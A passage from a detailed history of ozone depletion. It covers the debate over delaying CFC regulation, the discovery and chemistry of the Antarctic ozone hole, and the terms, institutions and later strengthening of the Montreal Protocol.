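The convention still helped later negotiators. The countries agreed to meet again in 1987 to consider formal controls, and the Soviet Union promised for the first time to share information about its CFC use. A production limit would require such figures, because a country's cuts can only be measured against its earlier production. The governments reached this agreement two months before British scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole.

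### Whether waiting was reasonable

The physicist S. Fred Singer, a sceptic about CFC controls, made a general case for research before regulation. In *Environmental Strategies with Uncertain Science*, he pointed to the dispute over supersonic aircraft. Scientists first estimated that water vapour from the aircraft would destroy a few percent of the ozone. Some later estimated that nitrogen oxides would destroy as much as 70%. By 1977 scientists thought the aircraft would probably increase ozone, and a couple of years later they expected a small decrease. A government that had set its rules by each new estimate would have reversed itself repeatedly.

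Singer proposed asking how much worse the harm would become during a delay, and how much scientists were likely to learn in the meantime. The 1976 forecast was a loss of 0.1% a year, so a seven-year delay would mean losing 0.7% of the ozone layer. The 1979 forecast was a 16.5% loss. If half of that occurred within 30 years, the average would be nearly 0.3% a year, or almost 2% over seven years. Either loss might seem tolerable if research would soon settle the matter.

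By the mid-1980s, researchers' models described some 200 reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974, and the reaction rates were better known. But the forecast was still too unstable for a government to safely base a decision on it. By 1985 it was back at about 15%, close to its 1979 level.

The dates also suggest that falling estimates did not cause the delay. Companies fought the production cap in 1980, when the council's latest estimate was 16.5%, so the later, lower estimates cannot explain their original resistance. According to Morone and Woodhouse, public concern had faded well before the evidence became more reassuring. The EPA was still promising a cap in March 1982, after the estimates had begun to fall, though the lower estimates did make the plan easier to abandon.

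Singer himself accepted low-cost steps as insurance where a plausible harm would be serious and costly to reverse, although he considered even the partial cuts agreed in 1987 premature. A cap near existing production could have been such a step. Because sales were depressed, it would probably have required little of companies at first, and it would have restrained them once demand recovered. Auctioning the permits might have made the cap more expensive for CFC users, but the EPA could have kept the cap and given the permits away. The case for waiting was therefore stronger against a ban on refrigerants than against a limit on growth.

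However, an American cap would have had a limited effect. Morone and Woodhouse thought that by the mid-1980s a single country could no longer do much about the world total, as the United States had earlier done with spray cans. That gave American industry a fair argument for waiting until other governments joined in.

### Whether the aerosol ban removed the pressure

The 1978 ban on CFC aerosols may have contributed to the delay by dealing with the most familiar use of CFCs. Consumers could stop buying spray deodorant, but few knew which products had been made using CFC solvents, such as those that cleaned the circuit boards in radios. After the ban, Americans could reasonably believe that the government had dealt with the problem.

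Most European countries that had not banned CFC sprays did not strictly limit other uses of CFCs either. If the American ban stalled further controls by satisfying the demand for action, these countries should have felt more pressure to act. The comparison is imperfect, since Europeans may have worried less about ozone from the start, but it suggests that a government could stall without an early success to make it complacent.

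The order in which the United States restricted uses of CFCs probably mattered more. Regulators had begun with the products that were easiest to replace, so any second step would affect industries with fewer alternatives and more reason to resist. Morone and Woodhouse feared that these industries could always ask for more certainty, hoping that the next report would be more favorable.

The first round of regulation also left critics a legal way to reopen the question. When the forecasts worsened again, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued the EPA in federal court to make it issue stricter rules under the 1977 Clean Air Act amendments.

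## What did the Antarctic ozone hole reveal, and how did it affect the treaty?

The Antarctic ozone hole showed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy half the ozone over a continent within weeks, through reactions that forecasts had left out. British scientists reported the loss in May 1985, two months after governments had settled for a convention without limits on CFCs. The public learned of the hole before formal talks on limits began, but scientists established its cause only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

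### The measurements at Halley Bay

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone in Antarctica since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. Its main record came from Halley Bay, a station at 76°S, where observers used a Dobson spectrophotometer. This instrument compares sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one much more strongly than the other, so the difference in brightness shows how much ozone is overhead.

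*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone had fallen considerably. October ozone at Halley first dropped below 200 Dobson units in 1983. By 1984, the spring ozone layer there was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. Shanklin thought at first that the loss was peculiar to Antarctica and of only scientific interest.

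Satellite data later showed the same fall all the way round the continent. Hartmann, Watson and colleagues, in *Observations and Theories Related to Antarctic Ozone Changes*, a chapter of an international review, gave these October figures for the belt between 70°S and 80°S:

| Year | Average (Dobson units) | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 306 | 240 |
| 1971 | 334 | 249 |
| 1972 | 337 | 237 |
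| 1979 | 333 | 235 |
| 1980 | 270 | 212 |
| 1981 | 266 | 206 |
| 1982 | 283 | 186 |
| 1983 | 245 | 166 |
| 1984 | 240 | 162 |

Average ozone in the belt fell by 28% between 1979 and 1984. Scientists now define the ozone hole as the area where ozone drops below 220 Dobson units, and by that definition the belt had a hole from 1980. It is less clear whether the decline began earlier, because the Halley readings suggest a slight fall during the 1970s but the satellite figures show none.

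Forecasters expected total global ozone to fall by only about 1% per decade and had been watching the air near 40 km, but the Antarctic loss occurred between about 12 and 24 km. Farman and his co-authors criticised treating models of a single column of air at 30°N as estimates for the whole world.

They also argued that the winds in the lower stratosphere had not changed, so the cause was probably chemical. They suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic air unusually sensitive to chlorine. Later work replaced their proposed mechanism, in which chlorine altered the balance between two nitrogen oxides, but confirmed that both cold and chlorine were essential.

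### The flagged satellite readings

NASA's software marked doubtful satellite readings but kept them, and NASA scientists were studying them almost a year before the British paper appeared. In the popular version of the story, the satellite had detected the hole for years, but NASA's computers threw the evidence away. A teaching text from the Lawrence Hall of Science, *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, mistakenly tells students that NASA had instructed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range.

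The Nimbus-7 satellite, launched in October 1978, measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. Software converted these measurements into ozone amounts using 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, with totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. Bhartia and McPeters (2018), two members of the NASA team, explain in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* that the software flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, puts the cut-off for low readings at 180 units.

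Data processing ran about nine months late, so the team did not reach the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (August, according to Schmidt). Within hours, the team noticed the surge of flagged readings. The scientists first suspected the instrument, which had long outlived its one-year design life, but soon ruled out a fault. They then compared the readings with those from the South Pole station, which reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite's figure.

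The South Pole figures were wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument, and the group responsible withdrew them in 1986. Correct readings from Halley station could have settled the question, but the British had not sent them to the international data centre in Canada. New South Pole measurements resolved the doubt in October 1984, when they agreed with the satellite. In December the satellite team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. Farman's group had published by the time Bhartia showed the first satellite map of the hole there.

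Scientists had also missed other chances to compare results. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops centre about readings of around 200 units, asking whether satellites could confirm them and whether a volcanic eruption might be the cause. The Goddard centre, not Wallops, ran the ozone satellites, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that anyone passed the question on to Goddard. The Japanese scientist Shigeru Chubachi presented low readings from Syowa station at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed.

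Farman was less forgiving of NASA. In an oral history interview quoted by a reader under Schmidt's article, he said that the software had flagged about 70% of one October's data, but no one was alerted. He complained that NASA would spend millions on a satellite but would not pay one person to look at the results. Bhartia and McPeters were defending their own team, but their December 1984 conference summary supports their claim to have found the hole independently.

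There had also been earlier hints. In *Discovering the ozone hole*, Kleespies recalled that in 1978 he plotted the places where processing of satellite data from 1970–71 had failed. Some of the data had failed because the ozone value was below a limit, which he remembered as 200 units. Nobody knew at the time whether such values were real. A few low readings could not show a trend, whereas Halley had decades of measurements from one place. Schmidt blames poor communication for the delay and thinks another group would soon have found the hole if Farman's had not.

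### How polar clouds release chlorine

The chemistry begins in the Antarctic winter, when strong winds called the polar vortex circle the continent and isolate the air above it. The air between 10 and 20 km up cools to about −90 to −80°C, and water vapour and nitric acid then freeze into thin clouds known as polar stratospheric clouds.

Most chlorine in the lower stratosphere is normally locked up in the two reservoirs, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that reactions on the polar clouds release it again. Hydrogen chloride dissolves in the ice, and chlorine nitrate reacts with it there:

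ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the ice. Some crystals grow heavy enough to sink to much lower altitudes, taking the nitrogen with them. This prolongs the damage, because nitrogen dioxide would otherwise turn chlorine monoxide back into chlorine nitrate.

Chlorine gas does little harm in the dark. When the sun returns at the end of winter, light splits the gas:

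Cl₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl

The free atoms attack ozone and become chlorine monoxide, as they do higher in the stratosphere. But the polar lower stratosphere has too few loose oxygen atoms to free the chlorine quickly, as in the 1974 cycle. Instead, two molecules of chlorine monoxide combine, and sunlight breaks up the product:

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

The full cycle turns two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and leaves the chlorine free to repeat it. Because the cycle requires two chlorine monoxide molecules to combine, doubling their concentration roughly quadruples the rate at which they do so. This helps explain how a gradual rise in chlorine could cause a sudden loss of ozone.

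Steven Wofsy and colleagues also proposed a threshold. If hydrogen chloride exceeds half the amount of nitrogen oxides before the clouds form, reactions on the cloud particles leave large amounts of chlorine in its destructive form. Below that level, more of the chlorine returns to less reactive compounds. Hartmann's chapter treated this threshold as a possible reason for the abrupt change in the late 1970s, but nobody had yet reproduced the twenty-year record in a model.

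The loss slows when the air warms, the clouds evaporate and nitrogen oxides mix back in. In October 1987, ozone between 15 and 20 km altitude was more than 95% below its August level. The Arctic vortex is nearly 10°C warmer on average than the Antarctic one and often breaks up during the winter. Its clouds usually disappear before the sun returns, so scientists did not expect losses as severe there.

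### Three theories and the 1987 flights

In 1986 scientists were still debating three explanations of the hole. Some blamed chlorine and bromine from manufactured chemicals. Others thought the spring winds over Antarctica had begun to blow upwards, lifting air that was naturally poor in ozone. A third group thought that solar activity was producing extra nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. Each theory predicted a different mix of gases inside the hole:

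| Theory | Expected inside the hole | Found in 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufactured chlorine | Abundant chlorine monoxide and little reactive nitrogen | Chlorine monoxide at 100 to 500 times its level at middle latitudes |
| Changed winds | A rise in long-lived gases from the lower atmosphere | Little change in those gases during September while ozone fell |
| Solar activity | High levels of nitrogen oxides | Reactive nitrogen at 0.5 to 4 parts per billion, against 8 to 12 outside |

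Temperature records gave the wind theory some support. The lower stratosphere over Antarctica had cooled in October and November since 1979, which might have reflected a change in circulation. But the loss of ozone would also have cooled the air, and calculations put that cooling at about the observed amount. There was little or no cooling in August and September, when the damage begins.

In 1986 researchers at McMurdo Station, an American base in Antarctica, measured the atmosphere from the ground. They found low levels of hydrogen chloride and nitrogen compounds, and high levels of chlorine dioxide, a by-product of reactions involving chlorine monoxide. These results favoured the chlorine theory. However, most of the measurements covered the whole column of air overhead, so the researchers could not closely compare chlorine and ozone in the same patch of air.

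Aircraft could make that comparison. In August 1987, 160 scientists, engineers and technicians arrived in Punta Arenas, in southern Chile, for an international expedition, Zurer reported in *Complex Mission Set To Probe Origins of Antarctic Ozone Hole*. In *The Airborne Antarctic Ozone Experiment 30 years on*, Tuck (2017), the mission's project scientist, put its cost at about $15 million. Its funders included NASA and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an industry group.

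A converted spy plane, the ER-2, made 12 flights into or towards the hole, mostly at about 18 km. The pilot of the first flight turned back at 67°S because the air had reached −90°C and the fuel would soon have started to freeze. A larger aircraft, the DC-8, flew 13 missions at lower altitudes and measured the air above the plane.

The decisive evidence came from comparing two of the ER-2's flights. Graphs in NOAA's *Research Overview* show that on 23 August, chlorine monoxide rose sharply south of 65°S while ozone stayed almost level. On 16 September, ozone was low wherever chlorine monoxide was high. Anderson, Brune and Proffitt (1989) reported in *Ozone destruction by chlorine radicals within the Antarctic vortex* that chlorine monoxide had already reached 800 parts per trillion at the start of this period, when only about 15% of the ozone had gone. *In situ observations of ClO in the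 Antarctic* reports a level of only about 10 parts per trillion near 55°S, well outside the affected region.

The August flight showed that chlorine monoxide rose before most of the ozone was lost. Ozone then fell by a few percent a day as sunlight returned. A single flight that found high chlorine monoxide and low ozone together would have been weaker evidence, because air inside the vortex differs from the air outside in many ways.

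There was enough chlorine monoxide near 18.5 km to account for the ozone loss, provided that chemists had understood the two-molecule cycle correctly. They had not finished measuring its reaction rates, and they could not explain why chlorine monoxide dropped off sharply at lower altitudes where ozone was also declining. Bromine reactions accounted for perhaps 5 to 10% of the destruction at the ER-2's altitude.

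### The signing and the proof

The order of events limits how much the proof of the hole's cause could have influenced the treaty:

- In May 1985, Farman and his co-authors published the Halley measurements.
- On 7 November 1985, the *New York Times* printed a satellite map of the hole, which Rowland had supplied.
- In December 1986, governments began formal negotiations, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).
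- On 17 August 1987, the ER-2 made its first flight from Punta Arenas.
- On 16 September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a date that Burgess (2015) marks in *Benchmarks*. The ER-2 recorded its clearest match between chlorine monoxide and ozone loss on the same day.
- In October 1987, the expedition's findings identified chlorine chemicals as the main cause, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*.
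- On 15 March 1988, the Ozone Trends Panel released its summary, according to NASA's *Present state of knowledge of the upper atmosphere 1988* (1988).
- On 1 January 1989, the treaty took effect.

Tuck writes that the flights had an immediate impact on the Montreal meeting. Early results may have reached the delegates informally, and high chlorine monoxide would have interested them. But they could not have seen all the evidence, because the flight that produced the clearest evidence took place on the day of the signing, and the ER-2 kept flying until 22 September.

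Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, remembered the talks differently. He told a Senate committee that most scientists had regarded the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, since it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes (Benedick 2005). The models predicted no global loss for at least twenty years at existing emission levels, and the available measurements showed less ultraviolet light reaching the ground, not more. His account makes the diplomats look more far-sighted, because it has them acting without proof, but it fits the state of the science in August 1987, when the expedition to find the cause had only just set out.

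*Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, describes the negotiators as "spurred on" by the discovery of the ozone hole. This is plausible because most governments had rejected controls in March 1985 and accepted them thirty months later. Yet their plan to consider formal limits in 1987 predated the Halley paper, and forecasts of ozone loss were already rising again. The hole probably helped win public support for a treaty, but governments had other reasons to negotiate one. They agreed to only partial cuts, which suggests they did not treat the hole as proof of an emergency.

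The later evidence had a clearer effect. The Ozone Trends Panel brought together more than 100 scientists, who reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite records instead of just reviewing published papers. In the *Introduction* to its report, Watson, Albritton and colleagues wrote that the "weight of evidence strongly indicates" that manufactured chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic ozone loss.

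The panel also found losses over populated countries. After allowing for the solar cycle and the roughly two-year cycle in the winds, it found that average ozone between 30°N and 64°N had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986. The winter loss was 2.3 to 6.2%, while most models had predicted 0.8 to 2.0%. The panel was more cautious about the cause here, concluding that CFCs and other gases might explain all or part of the decline.

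The panel's reanalysis lowered at least one earlier estimate of ozone loss. Some scientists had used satellite data to claim that global ozone was falling by about 1% a year. The panel rejected this claim because it relied on unjustified assumptions about how fast part of the instruments was wearing out. Correcting the satellite data against ground stations reduced the estimated fall to about 2 to 3% over seven years, and a decline in solar activity probably explained a significant part of that.

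In a later account, Benedick dates the proof that CFCs caused the hole to March 1988 and writes that governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. DuPont also changed its position on CFCs that month. Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing, but greatly helped the public and officials accept a phase-out of chemicals on which a large industry depended.

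### Crutzen's bromine argument

The world had some warning about CFCs because chlorine damages ozone relatively slowly outside the polar regions. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued that if industry had built its products on bromine compounds instead, they would have caused a catastrophe before anyone understood why. He made this argument in his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), and returned to the theme in a 1997 lecture, *The stratospheric ozone hole*, whose summary called the hole "one of the greatest surprises in the history of the atmospheric sciences".

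Atom for atom, bromine destroys far more ozone than chlorine does. Its reservoir compounds break apart easily in sunlight, so it stays active even without polar clouds. Heavy use of long-lived bromine compounds could therefore have thinned the ozone layer worldwide and year-round.

Nobody can know how much of these bromine compounds industry would have made. Some bromine compounds, such as halons, are stable enough to reach the stratosphere, and about a fiftieth as many bromine atoms as chlorine atoms would have done the same damage. CFC output grew 10% a year until 1975, and at that rate output takes about forty years to grow fiftyfold. By this rough estimate, ozone losses as large as those of 1980 could have come decades sooner, possibly before Lovelock's voyage and the 1974 hypothesis. People might then have measured a worldwide loss without knowing which products to ban.

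## What did the Montreal Protocol require, and how was it tightened?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of five CFCs from 1998 and to stop increasing their use of three halons from 1992. These limits would have slowed but not stopped the build-up of chlorine in the stratosphere. But the treaty required regular reviews of the evidence and let members tighten existing limits without ratifying a new agreement each time. Between 1990 and 2016, members revised the treaty at seven meetings, replaced the cuts with almost complete phase-outs and added controls on many more chemicals.

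### The 1987 terms

Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), put the figures into a draft of the treaty himself. He did so after informal talks in Brussels on 29 and 30 June 1987, according to a footnote in UNEP's copy of the draft. Governments signed the final version eleven weeks later.

The final text, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), measured each country's limits against what that country had used in 1986. Industrial countries had to meet this timetable:

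- From 1 July 1989, a country's yearly CFC consumption could not exceed its 1986 level.
- From 1 January 1992, its halon consumption could not exceed the 1986 level.
- From 1 July 1993, its CFC consumption could not exceed 80% of the 1986 level.
- From 1 July 1998, its CFC consumption could not exceed 50% of the 1986 level.

The treaty defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can count those three quantities, but nobody can directly measure how much gas leaks from millions of refrigerators. The definition excludes CFCs already inside finished products, so a country does not have to count the coolant in refrigerators it imports.

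The protocol set separate limits on production at the same percentages, but producers could exceed them by 10% of their 1986 output, or 15% once the 50% cut applied. They could use this allowance only to supply developing countries or to take over production from another party's factories.

Other clauses eased the terms for particular countries. A country that had made less than 25,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1986 could transfer part of its production limit to another party, or receive part of one from another party. Countries that were already building CFC factories under national legislation passed before 1987 could add the new output to their 1986 baseline if they finished the factories by the end of 1990 and kept national consumption below 0.5 kg per person. Members of the European Economic Community could meet the consumption limits jointly, so one member could cut less if another cut more.

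The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven countries, representing at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. This reduced the risk that a few early members would bear the costs while most producers carried on as before. Countries could not exempt themselves from individual clauses when they joined.

The 1987 cuts were modest compared with the treaty's stated aim. Its preamble calls for "precautionary measures" against ozone-depleting substances, "with the ultimate objective of their elimination", but makes progress towards that goal depend on scientific knowledge, technology and cost. Governments had therefore accepted in principle that CFCs might have to be eliminated, but had not agreed on a date.

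### Limits on groups of chemicals

The treaty set one limit for CFCs as a group and another for halons, rather than a limit for each chemical. A country calculates its total for each group by multiplying each chemical's tonnage by its ozone depletion potential and adding the results. In 1987, the ozone depletion potential was 1.0 for CFC-11, CFC-12 and CFC-114, 0.8 for CFC-113 and 0.6 for CFC-115. The values for the three halons were 3, 6 and 10.

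Suppose that in 1986 a country used 6,000 tonnes of CFC-12 in refrigerators and 5,000 tonnes of CFC-113 to clean electronics. Its baseline was:

(6,000 × 1.0) + (5,000 × 0.8) = 10,000 weighted tonnes

The 80% limit allowed it 8,000. If its refrigerator makers had no substitute, the country could leave their supply alone and cut CFC-113 to 2,500 tonnes:

(6,000 × 1.0) + (2,500 × 0.8) = 8,000 weighted tonnes

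Electronics firms would halve their use of CFC-113, while refrigerator makers would cut nothing. The country could use another 1.25 tonnes of CFC-113 for each tonne of CFC-12 it gave up. The 50% limit allowed only 5,000 weighted tonnes, so the refrigerator makers would eventually have to cut too, even if the electronics firms stopped using CFC-113.

The EPA had wanted its abandoned 1980 production cap to allow the same flexibility. The treaty allowed it only within each group of chemicals, so a country could not offset extra halons by cutting CFCs.

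Ozone depletion potentials measure the total damage a chemical eventually does, but not how soon the damage occurs. Methyl chloroform, a solvent the 1987 treaty left out, has a potential of only 0.10 to 0.16. UNEP's *Synthesis Report* (1989) nevertheless found that it was contributing about as much to ozone loss at the time as CFC-11 or CFC-12, because industry made a great deal of it and most of the damage from the longer-lived gases was still to come. Methyl chloroform has a lifetime of about 6.3 years, so only about a fifth of it would remain ten years after emissions stopped, compared with about 90% of the CFC-12. Cutting the solvent was therefore one of the few ways to lower atmospheric chlorine quickly.

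### The assessment panels

The treaty required its parties to reassess the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. Before each assessment, panels of experts had to report on the science, the environmental effects, the technology and the economics. A working group set up four panels at a meeting in The Hague in October 1988, before the treaty took effect. The parties later merged the technology and economics panels into the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel.

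Governments needed reliable advice on technology. *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two attempts to provide it in 1979. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its CFC use by at most 25% at any price, and a National Academy of Sciences committee put the maximum at 50%. Both relied partly on surveys and interviews with industry. People who thought larger cuts were possible lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the companies' answers.

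The technology panel recruited engineers and managers. About 110 experts from 22 countries wrote its first report, working in separate groups on refrigeration, foams, solvents, aerosols and halons. Most came from companies that used the chemicals. The organisers excluded CFC manufacturers until 1990 because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

Companies that used CFCs took the unusual step of lending their best people to help a regulator restrict them. They needed help because the 50% cut was already law and governments were discussing larger ones. American users were under particular pressure, since they could no longer meet the limits by giving up CFC spray cans. Panel membership let competing firms solve problems together without breaking antitrust law. It also gave them early information about which substitutes were likely to sell.

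The organisers chose panel members with conflicting interests to guard against bias. Firms that sold substitutes wanted a rapid change, while firms that used CFCs would pay if it came too fast, and both knew enough to challenge weak claims. But *Issues in Science and Technology* reports that where participants thought they could block further controls, the panel attracted less serious members and produced weaker reports. The article has reason to stress the successes, since it recommends the same method for climate policy, but it makes clear that they depended on industry expecting regulation anyway, because that was when firms cooperated most.

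The panel's 1989 findings were far more optimistic than those of 1979. It judged that the world could cut the five CFCs and carbon tetrachloride by at least 95% by 2000. Foam makers, who used about a quarter of the world's CFCs, could cut their use by 60 to 70% by 1993. Electronics and metal-cleaning firms could stop using CFC-113 entirely by 2000, often by switching to water or plant-based solvents. Refrigeration would take longest, because people would keep running their old cars and refrigerators for years.

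The panel expected HCFCs and HFCs to replace only about 40% of CFC demand. New products and processes would meet the other 60%, which made the forecast less dependent on any single new chemical. However, the panel assumed that the new compounds would pass safety tests whose final results were at least three years away.

### Adjustments, amendments and voting

The parties can change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment tightens the timetable for a chemical the treaty already covers, and an amendment adds new chemicals or duties. An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it, and ratification can take many years. By early 2008, only 135 of the 191 parties had ratified an amendment agreed in Beijing in 1999, according to *Landmark Agreement to Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation* (Kaniaru, Shende and Zaelke, 2008).

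Adjustments are much faster. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it, and the decision normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice. A proposal can therefore become binding in little more than a year. The treaty text makes adjustments binding on all parties and contains no opt-out, although Kaniaru and colleagues write that a party may opt out. In 1990 the US Congress included future adjustments in the Clean Air Act's definition of the Protocol.

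The parties must first try to agree on adjustments by consensus. Under the 1987 rule in UNEP's *Article 2*, an adjustment without consensus needed a two-thirds majority of those voting, and that majority had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. This favoured the large industrial users, because countries that together accounted for more than half of consumption could block an adjustment however many others wanted it.

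The London Amendment of 1990 removed the consumption test. A two-thirds majority must now include most of the developing countries and most of the industrial countries that vote, so neither group can impose a timetable on the other. The parties vote only as a last resort. In 2007, for example, all 191 accepted a large adjustment by consensus.

A different rule protected the 50% cut due in 1998, which the parties had agreed to in 1987. The cut would apply automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise, so its supporters did not need to win another vote.

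### Trade with countries outside the treaty

A country that stayed out of the treaty could have expanded its CFC industry while others cut theirs. The negotiators discouraged this by restricting trade with non-members. Parties had to stop importing CFCs and halons from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. They also had to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of those products from non-members. They were to consider doing the same for goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents.

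The treaty also restricted exports. From 1993, developing countries that had joined could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. Industrial countries still could, but they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. If an industrial country sold 1,000 tonnes to a non-member, that amount counted as its own consumption and left 1,000 tonnes less for customers at home. Parties also agreed to discourage exports of CFC technology to non-members and to stop subsidising the sale of CFC factories to them.

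A country that hadn't joined could still avoid the import bans if it followed the limits and supplied data to prove it. It therefore had little to gain from staying outside unless it meant to keep using CFCs. Waiting to join did not help either, because latecomers immediately had to meet all the limits that then applied to the original members.

### Developing countries and the Multilateral Fund

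Article 5 gave developing countries an extra ten years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kg of the controlled chemicals per person a year. Their CFC freeze would come in 1999 and their 50% cut in 2008. They would measure the cuts against their average consumption in 1995–97 or against 0.3 kg per person, whichever was lower. A country could therefore raise its future allowance by using more CFCs in those years, up to the 0.3 kg limit.

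That ceiling was high for the largest countries. China and India had about two billion people between them in 1990, so at 0.3 kg per person they could have used about 600,000 weighted tonnes a year, roughly three-quarters of the tonnage produced worldwide in 1978. Neither country had joined by the time the parties met in London in June 1990. Tolba told the meeting that the public in developing countries was far more concerned about poverty, housing, medical care and clean water than about ozone (*Statement by Mostafa K. Tolba*, 1990). He wanted these countries to have the money and technology to skip CFCs as they industrialised.

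The 1987 treaty had promised such help without setting up a way to pay for it. The London meeting created the Multilateral Fund, to which industrial countries contribute. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up a chemical, meaning costs a company would not otherwise have. For example, a refrigerator maker might receive money to convert its production line to a new coolant, but not to build a factory it would have built anyway.

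An executive committee of seven industrial and seven developing countries manages the fund. Four agencies, including UNEP and the World Bank, carry out the work. Equal representation made the fund easier for developing countries to accept than one under donor control. They also had a reason to report their use accurately, since they needed figures to justify a project.

### Non-compliance

Every party had to report its production, imports and exports each year. A new party also had to report its 1986 figures, or its best estimates of them, within three months of joining, because the 20% and 50% cuts were measured against that year.

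The 1987 text left the parties to decide later how to treat a country that broke the limits. They adopted a temporary procedure in 1990 and a permanent one in 1992. Under the permanent procedure, another party, the secretariat or the country itself can bring a case to an Implementation Committee of ten parties. The committee looks for an agreed solution and reports to the full meeting of the parties. That meeting can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's treaty rights, including its right to trade in the chemicals with other parties.

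A government that expects to miss a deadline can admit it early and ask for help. But the non-compliance procedure depends largely on governments' own figures, so it is much weaker against production that a government conceals or does not know about.

### Seven revisions

Kaniaru and colleagues, citing notes of a conversation with Tolba, report that he described the treaty's development as "start and strengthen". One of them, Durwood Zaelke, recalled in an article with Zerin Osho in The New Indian Express (2026) that Tolba used the phrase over lunch in Cairo in 2006. Megumi Seki, acting head of the treaty's secretariat, said in Mongabay's *Ever-evolving Montreal Protocol a model for environmental treaties* (2021) that the secretariat had adopted the phrase too.

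Tolba was looking back almost twenty years later, so his remark does not prove that governments had planned the later phase-outs in 1987. They had planned to reconsider the limits, however, and had written down the procedure for doing so. The main revisions were:

| Meeting | Main changes | New evidence or substitutes | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End of CFCs, halons and carbon tetrachloride by 2000, and of methyl chloroform by 2005; Multilateral Fund | Chlorine confirmed as the main cause of the ozone hole; a 95% CFC cut judged feasible | India and China would not join without aid; the United States at first opposed a new fund |
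| Copenhagen, 1992 | End of halons by 1994, and of CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform by 1996; first limits on HCFCs and methyl bromide | Ozone losses found in spring and summer as well as winter; CFC substitutes arriving early | Israel, a large methyl bromide producer, and some developing countries opposed strict limits on it |
| Vienna, 1995 | End of methyl bromide by 2010 in industrial countries; first HCFC dates for developing countries | Better evidence on bromine; more alternatives | Developing countries wanted late dates and more aid |
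| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide date moved to 2005, or 2015 for developing countries; trade licences | More alternatives to methyl bromide; CFC smuggling | Farmers without a workable replacement |
| Beijing, 1999 | Limits on HCFC production as well as consumption; end of bromochloromethane | New ozone-depleting solvents on sale | Many countries were slow to ratify |
| Montreal, 2007 | Earlier freeze and phase-out of HCFCs | HCFC use far above forecasts; substitutes for almost every use | Developing countries doubted the aid; donors had expected costs to fall |
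| Kigali, 2016 | Reduction of HFCs by 80 to 85% over about three decades | Evidence of HFCs' effect on the climate; coolants that cause less warming | India, the Gulf states and others wanted later dates |

These dates are for industrial countries unless the table states otherwise, and the phase-outs allow exemptions for a few uses considered essential.

### London and Copenhagen

The London and Copenhagen meetings made the largest changes to the CFC timetable, and they made them by adjustment. The table shows the most CFCs an industrial country could use under each version, as a percentage of its 1986 level:

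| Year | 1987 terms | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The London text dropped the 20% cut due in 1993, so its limit was briefly looser than the original, but it brought the 50% cut forward to 1995. It also let countries use a total of "150 per cent" of their 1986 level from July 1991 to December 1992, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's compendium of treaties. Because that period lasted eighteen months, the clause continued the freeze while the parties switched to counting by calendar year.

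Tolba told the London meeting that industry, scientists and governments all accepted that the 1987 targets would not save the ozone layer. Sixty countries had ratified the treaty by then, up from 34 in March 1989, and they accounted for more than 90% of production and consumption. Tolba asked governments to end CFCs by 2000, or sooner if possible, and to set dates for ending the substitutes. The meeting agreed to end CFCs by 2000, but it only required countries to report their use of HCFC substitutes and left phasing those out as a goal.

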